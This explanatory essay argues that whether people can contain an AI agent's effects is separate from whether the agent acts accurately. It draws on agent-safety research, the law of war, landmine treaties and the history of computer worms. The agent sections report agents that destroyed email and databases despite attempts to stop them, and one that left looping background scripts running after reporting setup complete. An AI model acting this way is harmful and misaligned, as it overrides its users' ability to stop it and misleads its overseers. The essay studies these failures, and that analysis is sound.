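# Containability of effects as a separate requirement from behavioral accuracy in AI agents

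## What does it mean for an agent's effects to be containable?

AI agents are artificial intelligence systems that act on a user's behalf, such as by sending messages, editing files or buying goods. An agent's effects are containable to the extent that people can limit, stop or reverse them. Containability is a separate property from how accurately the agent behaves.

Suppose a company asks an agent to publish a file in a public GitHub repository. The agent does so correctly, and over the next day strangers download copies. If the company then changes its mind, it can delete the file and rewrite the repository's history, but, as GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns, it cannot remove the data from other users' copies. It can only send those users instructions and hope they follow them. Email has a similar limit. According to Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email*,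 an Outlook user can recall a message only if the recipient has a work or school account in the same organization and has not yet opened it. An agent therefore cannot recall an email to an outside customer, even if it made no mistake in sending it.

### Agents, actions and effects

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, toward a goal set by a user. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires less and counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology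 (NIST), focuses on consequences, describing systems that plan and take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments. All three include the capacity to act, which is the part that matters for containability.

An agent acts by calling tools, which are other programs that do things like write a file or make a payment. An action is one such call, and an effect is a change outside the agent that follows from an action. When NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for public comment on agent security, it similarly limited its request to agents whose actions create "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk.

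An agent's effects include what other people and programs do in response to its actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) traces what can follow a change to shared code: reviewers spend time on it, it triggers automated processes, and outsiders may copy a public release. IMDA notes that an agent's change to a record can also trigger obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

A definition this wide needs a cut-off, since a person who reads an email may act on it for years. The choice of cut-off affects whether a particular action counts as containable. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated how reversible the actions of 536 agent tools are. They counted a deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, but ignored incidental notifications that a change might trigger. Sufi then reviewed a selection of the tools and rated 148 of them, giving 75 the same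 rating as before, 67 a less reversible one and six a more reversible one. The differences arose partly from different assumptions about what outsiders might observe. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review can't establish which set is right. It does suggest that people who agree about what a tool does can still disagree about whether its effects are recoverable.

Behavioral accuracy is how reliably an agent does what its user meant it to do, to the things the user meant it to act on. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has behaved inaccurately, even if it carries out the deletion correctly. Most agent tests measure something close to this: the average share of tasks an agent completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an average hides whether an agent succeeds every time or only on some runs of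 the same task. They tested 15 models on consistency and related properties and found that these had improved much less than success rates. Behavioral accuracy includes both how often an agent succeeds and how consistently.

### Before, during and after

Containability is whether people can bound an agent's effects beforehand, stop them while they are under way, or recall or reverse them afterwards.

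Bounding means limiting in advance what an agent's actions can reach, for how long and at what scale. One common method is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching anything outside it. Stopping means halting effects that have already begun. Once an effect has happened, people may be able to recall what the agent released, so that it has no further effect, or reverse a change, restoring the earlier state. Compensation is a weaker remedy that makes up for a change nobody can reverse. In Shi and DiFranzo's examples, a customer can easily reverse a mistaken change to a shopping cart, while a nonrefundable ticket may leave only compensation.

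Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, reached much the same division by sorting 695 documented incidents into twelve types. Three of these concern whether a user can bound what an agent will do (81 incidents), stop it while it acts (42), and reverse the result (42). The counts reflect which failures drew public attention, so they don't show how often agents in general fail in these ways.

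An agent's effects can be bounded, stoppable or reversible without being all three. An agent that can touch only one folder has tightly bounded effects, but if it deletes the folder and nobody kept a backup, the loss is permanent. An agent can also be stopped too late. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent start to delete her email. The commands she sent from her phone did not stop it, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Other effects happen too fast to interrupt but can be reversed. For example, if an agent rewrites a document before anyone can stop it, a saved copy can restore the old text. Some actions can be neither stopped in time nor reversed. Another agent in the same collection deleted a company's live database and its backups in about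 nine seconds, which left no time to intervene and removed the means of restoring the data.

Containability also depends on who is trying to contain the effect, and when. The company cannot delete the copy of its file that a stranger downloaded, though the stranger can at any time. An email that a colleague has not yet opened can be recalled, but that may no longer be possible a few hours later. Waghmare and Sufi's ratings account for who is acting, since each rating refers to a particular actor with the permissions and recovery tools that actor already has.

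### Accuracy and containability together

Accuracy and containability vary separately, so an action can fall into any of four cells.

| | People can contain the effects | People cannot contain the effects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent acts accurately** | It moves a meeting to the time its user asked for. The user can move it back. | **It publishes the right file in a public repository. Strangers keep copies.** |
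| **The agent acts inaccurately** | It puts the wrong item in a shopping cart. The user removes the item before paying. | It emails a customer list to the wrong outside address. The recipient reads it. |

The dispute over containability is about the top right cell, where the agent is accurate but its effects are not containable. In the bottom row, a more accurate agent would have avoided the trouble. Greater accuracy would not have helped with the published file, because the agent already did what its user asked. Waghmare and Sufi make the same assumption in their ratings of actions, which describe tool calls that succeed as requested and exclude malfunctions.

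Many harmless actions have uncontainable effects. A company that issues a press release, for example, wants it to spread beyond the company's control. Calling an effect uncontainable describes people's ability to contain it, whether or not they have any reason to.

In Anthropic's study of a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. This is a rough estimate that covers both accurate and inaccurate actions. Claude judged each call without seeing how the calls combined into longer sequences, and a series of individually reversible steps may add up to something irreversible. Coding work, with its many repeated file edits, makes up a large part of the sample and probably lowers the share. Still, most of what agents did in early 2026 seems to have been recoverable, with irreversible actions making up a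 small part of a very large volume.

### Containing the agent, containing its effects, limiting severity

An agent's effects can continue after an operator switches it off. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which a user gave an agent a monitoring task. The agent started two background scripts, reported that setup was complete, and finished. Both scripts kept running in loops with no stopping condition. When the user asked what would happen with ten such requests, the agent correctly listed the problems, including the difficulty of shutting everything down later, but left the existing scripts running.

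Effects can also persist in the physical world. Wang and colleagues cite an Australian telecommunications firm whose incident-management bot kept sending out field technicians in error while staff tried to stop it. Halting the bot did not recall those already on the road.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own state, meaning the context and information it has accumulated, from the state of the world that its actions have changed. An operator can always roll back the agent's own state by cutting off the later part of its record, but can roll back the world only in part, depending on what the agent did. After a rollback, the agent may have no record of an email it sent, even though the recipient has already answered it.

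Shutting down an agent may not stop or undo its effects. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for managing agents much as an operating system manages programs, points out that an agent may have requests in progress when it is shut down, and may have passed credentials on. It recommends canceling the requests, revoking the credentials, and recording a plan to remedy the effects of any request that can no longer be canceled. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a log that lets operators roll back an agent's actions, but acknowledges that the log cannot guarantee that sent emails or published messages can be reversed.

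An effect's severity is separate from its containability. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, deleted and recreated an environment and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues include this among their failure cases, and it was serious for the customers, but the outage affected one service in one region, and it ended. In another of their cases, an agent exploring a booking system removed someone from a waitlist. The loss was small, but the agent could not reverse it, and the person had no connection with the agent or its user.

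Practitioners disagree on how severity and reversibility are related. IMDA treats reversibility as one of several factors that determine how severe an impact is. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA presents as a case study, scores severity and reversibility separately before it lets an agent handle a type of IT request. But its three tiers pair low severity with full reversibility, moderate severity with partial reversibility, and high severity with limited reversibility, so a request with mild but permanent effects has no obvious place.

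A formula from Rabanser and colleagues shows how a measure of severity can miss containability altogether. They start from a list of constraints, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and score safety as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks that break a constraint) × (average severity of those breaches).

An agent that breaks a constraint in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95, while one that breaks none scores 1, however far the effects of its permitted actions spread. Publishing the file therefore doesn't lower the agent's score unless the evaluator adds a constraint against irreversible disclosure.

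### One requirement or two?

The evaluator's choice about that extra constraint is one case of the general question of whether containability is an additional requirement on agents or already part of "acting correctly."

The inclusive reading of accuracy has established support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that a designer who tells a system to perform a task usually means something like "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". If so, an agent that causes effects its user would never have accepted has misunderstood the task, and its behavior was inaccurate.

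*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes an agent hurrying across a room, which can break a vase on the shortest path or take slightly longer to walk around it, and an agent making an omelette, which has to break eggs. If the designer sets it at the right level, a penalty for disturbing the environment makes the first agent avoid the vase and still lets the second break the eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a side effect. Publishing the file seems more like breaking the eggs, since outsiders cannot read it without receiving it. Whether a correct agent should still have delayed, asked first or limited the audience depends on how much the instruction to publish already implied.

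In its reply to CAISI's request for comment, Anthropic (2026) described agents that stay within their permissions, pursue the user's stated goal and still do harm, which it called "a failure where nothing malfunctioned". It added that whether a behavior counts as a failure often depends on the setting, what the user intended and what followed, and that no definition can fix these in advance. The law of war has separate requirements for whether an attacker can aim a weapon and whether the attacker can limit its effects. If containability is part of correctness for software agents, developers can pursue it by specifying tasks more fully and testing against the fuller specification. But if it is a separate requirement, an agent could pass every such test and still be unfit to release.

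## Why does the law of war ask separately whether a weapon can be aimed and whether its effects can be limited?

A weapon can hit exactly what its user aimed at and still harm civilians, either because the blast was too large for the place or because the effects went on spreading. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, therefore has one test for aim and another for effects. Both are in Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It defines three kinds of indiscriminate attack:

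- (a) attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, such as blind fire;
- (b) attacks with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
- (c) attacks with a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

Clause (b) covers whether a weapon can be aimed, and clause (c) covers whether its effects can be limited. A military objective is, roughly, something whose destruction would give the attacker a definite military advantage.

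States adopted the article by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions, according to the *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of IHL. France voted against it, fearing that such a complex paragraph would hamper defense against an invader, but did not exempt itself from the article when it later joined the treaty. The ICRC lists the same definition as Rule 12 of customary law, which binds states through their general practice even if they never signed the treaty. It found that states outside the treaty, including India and the United States, supported the definition, and it found no official practice to the contrary.

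### Why good aim was not enough

The two tests grew out of earlier drafters' failure to settle what makes an attack indiscriminate. In *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2025) describes two ways to define the term. A definition based on outcomes covers any attack that harms civilians. It would make most fighting near civilians unlawful and reward defenders for hiding among them, yet it would miss an attack on civilians that hit nobody. A definition based on intentions covers only attacks that are not meant for a military target, so it would allow an attacker who aims at a barracks to destroy the district around it. The Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare, drafted in 1923, left it unclear which definition applied.

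The 1977 definition starts with the attacker's intention and adds two constraints. Under the aiming clause, an attacker cannot claim to be targeting a barracks while using a weapon too inaccurate to hit one. The effects clause prevents attackers from excusing unlimited harm as the by-product of a well-aimed strike.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the idea behind the aiming clause in the case of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb in 1995. The judges found that the unguided rocket could not hit specific targets from the range at which it was fired. A more accurate weapon would have resolved this objection.

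It would not help in another of Sari's examples, where an enemy unit is in the basement of a high-rise full of civilians. A guided bomb can hit the building, so the attack passes the aiming clause. Whether it passes the effects clause depends on what the attacker expects to happen to the residents. The ICRC makes the same point about explosive weapons in cities in *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* (2020). More accurate delivery would reduce the area affected, but using a munition with a destructive radius much larger than its target may still break the law, "even when precision-guided".

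Both clauses concern what an attacker can expect at the time of the attack. Sari writes that firing a grossly inaccurate missile at a target in a large city is indiscriminate even if the missile malfunctions or happens to hit only a military objective. Effects are likewise judged by the harm the planners expected, regardless of what actually followed. In the terms used for AI agents, the effects clause is mainly about bounding. A separate provision, Article 57(2)(b), covers stopping by requiring an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

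### A biological weapon that arrives on target

Suppose an attacker releases a contagious agent over a military base, which is a lawful target, and all of it lands inside the fence. Some of the infected soldiers then go home on leave, and their families and neighbors fall ill. By this point the attacker cannot steer or stop the disease.

The ICRC illustrates the effects clause with biological weapons, an example it takes from a US Air Force pamphlet. Even if the attacker directs them at a military objective, their effects then escape the attacker's control and may reach soldiers and civilians alike. The ICRC concludes from what states have said and done that the clause is about weapons whose effects are "uncontrollable in time and space" and likely to strike both groups without distinction. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, raises a similar problem.

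Other cases depend on how people use the weapon. The ICRC's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (1987) gives fire and water as examples. A fire may burn out within a fortified position or spread into a town. Most of the people who wrote the *Commentary* had taken part in the negotiations as ICRC delegates. Laurent Gisel, an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, repeats its examples in *Conduct of Hostilities* (2015), a volume from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law. An effect can also fall under the clause without spreading by itself. Sari includes the blast and fragments of ordinary explosives, which last only an instant but may cover too wide an area.

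Biological weapons clearly illustrate the effects clause but are a poor test of it, because separate treaties ban them outright and the clause isn't needed to condemn them. The ICRC's explanation also depends on the harm they do as well as their spread, since it says they necessarily create a risk of *excessive* civilian casualties. A biological agent that spread widely but did almost no harm might not violate the clause.

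### What "as required" adds

The effects clause prohibits weapons whose effects cannot be limited "as required" by the law, but it does not itself set the limits. The ICRC concedes that this "begs the question as to what those limitations are". Sari, following an earlier commentary by three legal scholars, finds those limits in three other parts of the protocol.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Another rule protects the natural environment against widespread, long-term and severe damage. A third restricts attacks on or near dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, where a strike could release floodwater or radiation.

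Under proportionality, the same effects can be acceptable in one place and unlawful in another. The British military manual, which Gisel quotes, allows a weapon with a wider area of effect against tanks scattered across an unpopulated desert than against a single communications site in a crowded area. The environmental limit is less flexible, because a larger military advantage does not justify damage above the threshold.

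None of these rules requires a weapon to have no effects beyond its target. During the negotiations, several governments argued that a total ban on incidental civilian harm would be unrealistic because soldiers and civilians are often close together. An ICRC representative agreed that an impracticable rule against any civilian losses would damage the law's credibility. Some governments, including Romania's, opposed a proportionality rule, worrying that it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. The negotiators accepted the rule only together with duties to take precautions.

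An attacker must take all *feasible* precautions to reduce civilian harm, but the prohibitions on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks are, in the ICRC's words, "absolute and not subject to feasibility". An attacker may not use a weapon that would have excessive effects, even if no other weapon is available.

The ICRC thinks attackers must count indirect effects, but only those that are reasonably foreseeable. If a bomb cuts the power to a water system, for example, the resulting loss of clean water is part of the harm. The ICRC doubts that armed forces take enough account of such effects when they plan attacks, and suggests that some attacks they judged proportionate would not have passed the proportionality test if they had.

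### Judging a weapon and judging an attack

Article 51(4) applies to attacks, so whether using a weapon is lawful under it can depend on the target, the place and the time. The Orkan judgment concerned how particular forces had used the rocket, at a particular range, against a city, and did not ban the rocket itself. Customary Rule 71 is broader and prohibits the use of weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", whatever the target. The rule applies equally in wars between states and in civil wars, according to *The Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts*.

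It is less clear whether uncontrollable effects alone can put a weapon in that category. The ICRC's explanation of Rule 12 cites only the aiming clause as the basis for Rule 71. But a more recent ICRC position paper (2026) on autonomous weapons treats a weapon as prohibited if it fails either test. The ICRC's discussion of Rule 71 also names both tests as the ones states cite most often. The ICRC therefore seems to accept that a weapon can be prohibited for its effects alone, though its written reasoning is firmer for weapons that cannot be aimed.

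The threshold for calling a weapon indiscriminate by nature is also disputed. On the narrow view, a weapon qualifies only if nobody could ever use it lawfully. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* takes this position, describing such weapons as incapable of being used in accordance with distinction and proportionality. (Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives, not at civilians.) On the broader view, a weapon is banned if its normal or expected use would be indiscriminate, even if it could be used lawfully in exceptional cases.

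The negotiating record partly supports both views. In a passage that Gisel quotes, the drafting committee reported that "many but not all" of those who commented did not read the definition as implying that some weapons are indiscriminate in all circumstances. They thought it covered weapons that are legitimate in some situations and have unlawful effects in others. This favors the narrow view, since lawfulness would then depend mostly on judgments about particular attacks. However, in discussing Article 36, which requires states to review new weapons, the committee said that reviewers should consider a weapon's "normal or expected use" and need not foresee every possible misuse.

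Article 36 gives the broader view only indirect support. It sets out what a state must examine, and a state that finds a weapon unlawful in some circumstances can restrict its use without giving it up.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that states may never use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilian targets from military ones. The United Kingdom had argued that a low-yield nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, might cause comparatively few civilian casualties. The court pointed out that no state defending such limited uses had specified the circumstances that would justify one. Even so, it could not conclude with certainty that using nuclear weapons would always break the law of armed conflict.

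The opinion shows that whether a weapon is categorically banned depends heavily on the threshold. If one lawful use is enough, almost any weapon escapes a ban, because there is usually some empty stretch of desert or sea where it would harm no civilians. If the threshold is based on expected use, a weapon made for use near cities has to pass the test there. The negotiating record better supports the first view as an account of what states agreed to ban, but the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to field a weapon, who has to consider where soldiers will probably use it.

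### Landmines

States tried to write containability into technical rules for landmines. A soldier can lay a mine exactly where he intends, on a route that enemy troops use. It stays there until the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle sets it off. Even though the mine was placed accurately, its effects can last long enough to harm a farmer who takes the same route ten years after the troops leave.

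In 1996 states tightened an earlier agreement on mines by adopting Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its recording and clearance rules provide a slow way to recall mines after they are laid. The forces that lay a minefield must record its location and contents so that someone can find the mines later. Once active hostilities end, the parties must clear minefields without delay or keep them fenced and guarded.

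The protocol also limits how long many anti-personnel mines can stay active. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery, and hand-laid mines outside fenced and monitored areas, must both self-destruct and self-deactivate. A mine self-destructs by blowing itself up after a set time, and self-deactivates when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With self-deactivation as a backup, at most one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

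For a field of 10,000 mines, this allows up to 1,000 to remain after a month and up to ten to be live after four months. The backup therefore has to disable about 99% of the mines that the first mechanism missed. A standard like this allows for some mines outlasting the limit, but it is specific enough for engineers to test, unlike the phrase "cannot be limited as required".

Many governments thought this inadequate. In October 1996, five months after states agreed on the amended protocol, Canada called for a treaty banning anti-personnel mines altogether. The resulting convention, adopted in 1997, prohibits their use, production, stockpiling and transfer, whether or not the mines self-destruct. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. More than 160 states joined.

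Supporters of a ban objected that the technical rules relied on armies keeping accurate records and maintaining fences during a war. Long-lived mines remained lawful inside marked areas, and governments could postpone complying with the self-destruction standard for up to nine years. According to the convention's preamble, mines were meanwhile killing or injuring hundreds of people every week and hindering reconstruction and the return of refugees.

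Another objection was that either a soldier or a child can set off a self-destructing mine during its 30 days of life. This is closer to a failure of aim, repeated each time someone approaches, and a perfect timer would not fix it. The ban is therefore mixed evidence on containability. States rejected partial containment, but partly because the weapon was also indiscriminate while active. The United States, which never joined the ban, has argued that mines with reliable timers avoid the lasting danger to civilians.

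Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in mid-2025 and left the ban between December 2025 and February 2026. In March 2025, the Baltic and Polish defense ministers had said in a joint statement that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland also cited the threat from Russia, which is not a member of the convention. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention during its war with Russia, although the text has no provision for suspension and a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only after the conflict ends.

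These governments based their decision on military need and did not argue that mines had become easier to contain. The five withdrawing states had also joined Amended Protocol II, so they have gone back from a ban on mines to its rules on records, fences and timers, which only partly contain the effects of mines.

### Does the effects clause add anything to proportionality?

A skeptic can argue that the effects clause is just the proportionality rule under another name. Sari's analysis supports much of this. On that reading, an attack that incidentally harms civilians is indiscriminate under the clause only if the harm is excessive. In the high-rise example, Sari sets aside the rules on the environment, dams and power stations as irrelevant, which leaves proportionality to decide the case.

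The treaties on mines support the same conclusion. The ICRC notes that the 1980 protocol and its 1996 amendment both repeat the definition of indiscriminate attacks but replace the effects clause with the proportionality test. The drafters may have thought the two were interchangeable, or found proportionality easier to apply.

One reply is that proportionality is only one of the three limits Sari lists. An attack in a remote area might threaten no civilians but still cause environmental damage that the protocol prohibits. So the clause covers more than proportionality, but the environmental rule would prohibit the attack even without the clause.

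Gisel goes further, saying that "as required" refers notably to proportionality and the environment, but that the clause also covers weapons whose effects nobody can control in time and space. On this reading, lack of control is a defect separate from any breach of the rules on proportionality or the environment.

There is a practical reason to require separately that a weapon's effects can be limited. To apply proportionality, a commander must weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. For a bomb, the commander can estimate that harm from the blast radius and the number of people nearby. A contagious biological agent has no such radius, and the harm depends on where people travel in the following weeks. A skeptic would answer that the proportionality rule already rules out such an attack, because a commander who cannot estimate the harm has no basis for calling it proportionate.

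That answer works if commanders treat unknown harm as a reason to hold back. But they could instead count only the harm they can predict, and the ICRC's doubts about how armed forces handle indirect effects suggest that this happens. A separate test for effects makes it harder to ignore unpredictable harm, since the attacker has to show that the effects have a limit before weighing them. The test therefore adds most to proportionality for weapons whose effects spread or persist, and little for an ordinary bomb. Even if the skeptic is right about proportionality, accurate aim alone doesn't make an attack lawful.

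## What does the history of worms show about software nobody could call back?

A computer worm usually has code that copies it from machine to machine and a payload that runs on each machine it reaches. A worm can do exactly what its author wanted on the first machine and then spread to machines the author never thought about. In several of the best-documented cases, all the damage came from the spreading rather than the payload.

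### Xerox PARC, around 1980

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where an office network linked more than 100 Alto computers, an early kind of personal workstation. Many sat idle at night, and *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes their attempt to use the idle ones as one large machine. Their programs found idle computers, copied themselves onto them, and replaced any copy that disappeared. One worm showed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people, and a third tested network connections among as many as 120 machines.

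The two researchers limited the worms in advance. None contained code for writing to a disk, so a worm could not damage files that someone had left in a machine. A worm also couldn't take over a computer in use, because an Alto had to accept a request to restart before it would load anything new.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning dozens of computers had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself there and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted while moving between machines. They could not tell which computers still held working copies, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

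They had worried about this possibility and had built in an emergency stop, a network message that made every copy stop running. It worked at once, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. Each machine needed only a restart, but someone had to walk to it because nobody could restart a crashed Alto over the network.

A worm could also grow out of control without a corrupted copy. If a worm had two copies at opposite ends of a cable and someone briefly disconnected the middle, each copy would register the other as dead and start a replacement. When the cable was reconnected, there would be twice as many copies as intended, even though each had followed its rule correctly based on wrong information. In response, Shoch and Hupp added more error checks and a separate monitoring program that could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past a limit. After the initial test period, the worms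 ran without trouble until the researchers stopped them, one of them for over a month.

### The Morris worm, 1988

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet. The Internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly for research. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed, and it carried no destructive payload.

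The Morris worm spread widely, but it also copied itself onto the same machines again and again until many of them slowed to a halt or crashed. Morris had included a check to prevent this, but he worried that defenders could use it to keep the worm out, so he weakened it to make the worm harder to stop. He badly misjudged how much extra copying would follow.

When he saw what was happening, Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The message arrived too late because the network was so clogged. Even if it had arrived in time, it would have been much weaker than the tool at PARC, because it could only advise strangers at hundreds of sites, who would then have had to believe it and act.

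The people dealing with the worm had nobody to coordinate them. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that no organization was responsible for the Internet as a whole. Users described not knowing whom to tell or which fix to trust. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but also cut them off from news about repairs. University experts still cleared the worm from most sites within two days. It had destroyed no files, and the main loss was staff and computer time. Two government laboratories put their own costs at $72,500 and $100,000.

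The often repeated figure of 6,000 infected computers is unreliable. Someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the machines there, and, according to GAO, press accounts were based on extrapolating that share to the whole Internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was closer. A commission at Cornell said only that the total was "surely in the thousands", and it called an industry estimate of $96 million in damage "grossly exaggerated".

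The Cornell commission found that Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely but not to destroy data, and saw no evidence that he intended it to copy itself uncontrollably. It still judged that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences and had made only minimal efforts to stop the worm, according to a university newspaper article summarizing the report, which Comer (1989) circulated. The commission had limited evidence about those efforts because Morris, on his lawyer's advice, declined to be interviewed and it couldn't reach the friend at Harvard.

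The appeals court upheld Morris's conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that he intended to enter other people's computers without authorization, but not that he intended the damage. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

In the terms used for AI agents, the Morris worm was partly a failure of accuracy. A better estimate of the copying rate might have prevented the crashes, but it would not have given Morris a way to withdraw the program from thousands of computers that belonged to other people.

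### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, attacked computers running certain Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm began to spread on January 25, 2003, and that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. If nothing had slowed it, one infected machine would have become 75,000 after about 16 doublings, in a little over two minutes.

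The worm's own traffic filled the available network capacity and slowed its spread, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted just under 75,000 infected addresses in the first half hour. They treated this as a minimum because their monitors could not see every infected machine.

Nobody knows what the worm's author wanted, so it is hard to say which effects were unintended. The worm had no malicious payload. Nicholas Weaver, one of the analysts, told SpaceDaily that its authors could have made it erase hard drives but had not. The flood of traffic alone caused flight cancellations, disabled cash machines and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington.

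Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. The blocking relieved congested networks but, as Moore and colleagues point out, did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so an hour's delay in responding to it would have let the number of infections roughly triple.

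The defenders were also lucky that Slammer's traffic was easy to recognize and used a channel that little else depended on. If it had resembled ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did. Individual machines were also simple to clear. A security expert quoted by IT World Canada said that owners could restart the database server, patch it or block the worm's route in. Microsoft had issued the patch six months earlier.

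### Welchia, August 2003

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later someone released another worm, Welchia, that entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its author programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004. Seltzer (2008), in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, calls Welchia the most famous attempt at a "good worm."

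On machines where its repairs worked, Welchia did what a careful technician would have done. But it swamped networks as it searched for more machines to repair. News reports at the time described disruption to Air Canada's check-in and to the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. The security specialist Schneier (2008) wrote in *Benevolent Worms* that the worm meant to fix infected systems "just created havoc".

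Welchia is the closest case in the history of worms to an agent that acts correctly and is still unacceptable, but it is an imperfect example. Its author presumably didn't intend the flood of traffic, and anyone who counts unwanted side effects as inaccuracy could say that Welchia had a bug. A slower version might have avoided the congestion.

Even if it had, the worm would still have altered computers its author knew nothing about. One reader who commented on Schneier's post deliberately kept an old Apple computer on an outdated operating system, because a project depended on reproducing how old software behaved on it. An uninvited update that was right for most computers would be wrong for that one, and a worm's author would not learn of the mistake and could not undo it. Welchia's expiry date would not have helped, because it came more than four months after the worm's release and removed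 the worm but left its changes in place.

Schneier argued that patching other people's machines without annoying them is good, but his main objection was to doing it without their permission. This objection is separate from uncontainability, because patching a machine without the owner's consent wrongs the owner even if every change is easy to reverse.

Several of his readers disagreed. One argued that a benevolent worm infects only machines that a malicious worm would have taken over anyway, so the owner is no worse off. Another compared an unpatched computer to a fire that its owner has no right to keep burning. Both arguments are reasonable for the infected machine but less convincing for everyone else on the network, who had nothing to repair and lost service anyway. The first argument also depends on the benevolent worm doing no more damage than the malicious one, which whoever releases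 it cannot check on machines they have never seen.

### WannaCry, May 2017

The WannaCry worm encrypted the files on each computer it infected and demanded payment to unlock them. Starting on May 12, 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and led to thousands of canceled appointments. Microsoft had released a patch for current versions of Windows two months before the attack.

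Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread that same afternoon without meaning to. He noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered the address to track infections. The program shut itself down if it got an answer from that address. The reason for the check is still unclear. A common guess, which Hutchins shared, is that it was a clumsy attempt to detect whether researchers were studying the program.

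The accidental stop did not restore files that the worm had already encrypted, and it protected only computers that could reach the address. The attackers would have struggled to restore files even for people who paid, because they had no dependable way to match payments to victims. Versions without a working stop appeared later, and in August 2018 a variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

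### What decided whether people could contain them

| Worm | Speed compared with human response | Way to stop it | Owner of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARC | Crashes spread overnight, before anyone was there to see them | Built in by the researchers, and it worked | Xerox |
| Morris | Thousands of machines by the next morning. Most sites took two days to clear it | None that Morris could use | Universities, laboratories, military sites |
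| Slammer | Most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Blocking took up to an hour | None | Tens of thousands of computers with scattered owners |
| Welchia | Networks congested within days | An expiry date over four months away | People who had not agreed |
| WannaCry | Worldwide within hours. Hutchins acted the same day | A check that he triggered by accident | Organizations in about 150 countries |

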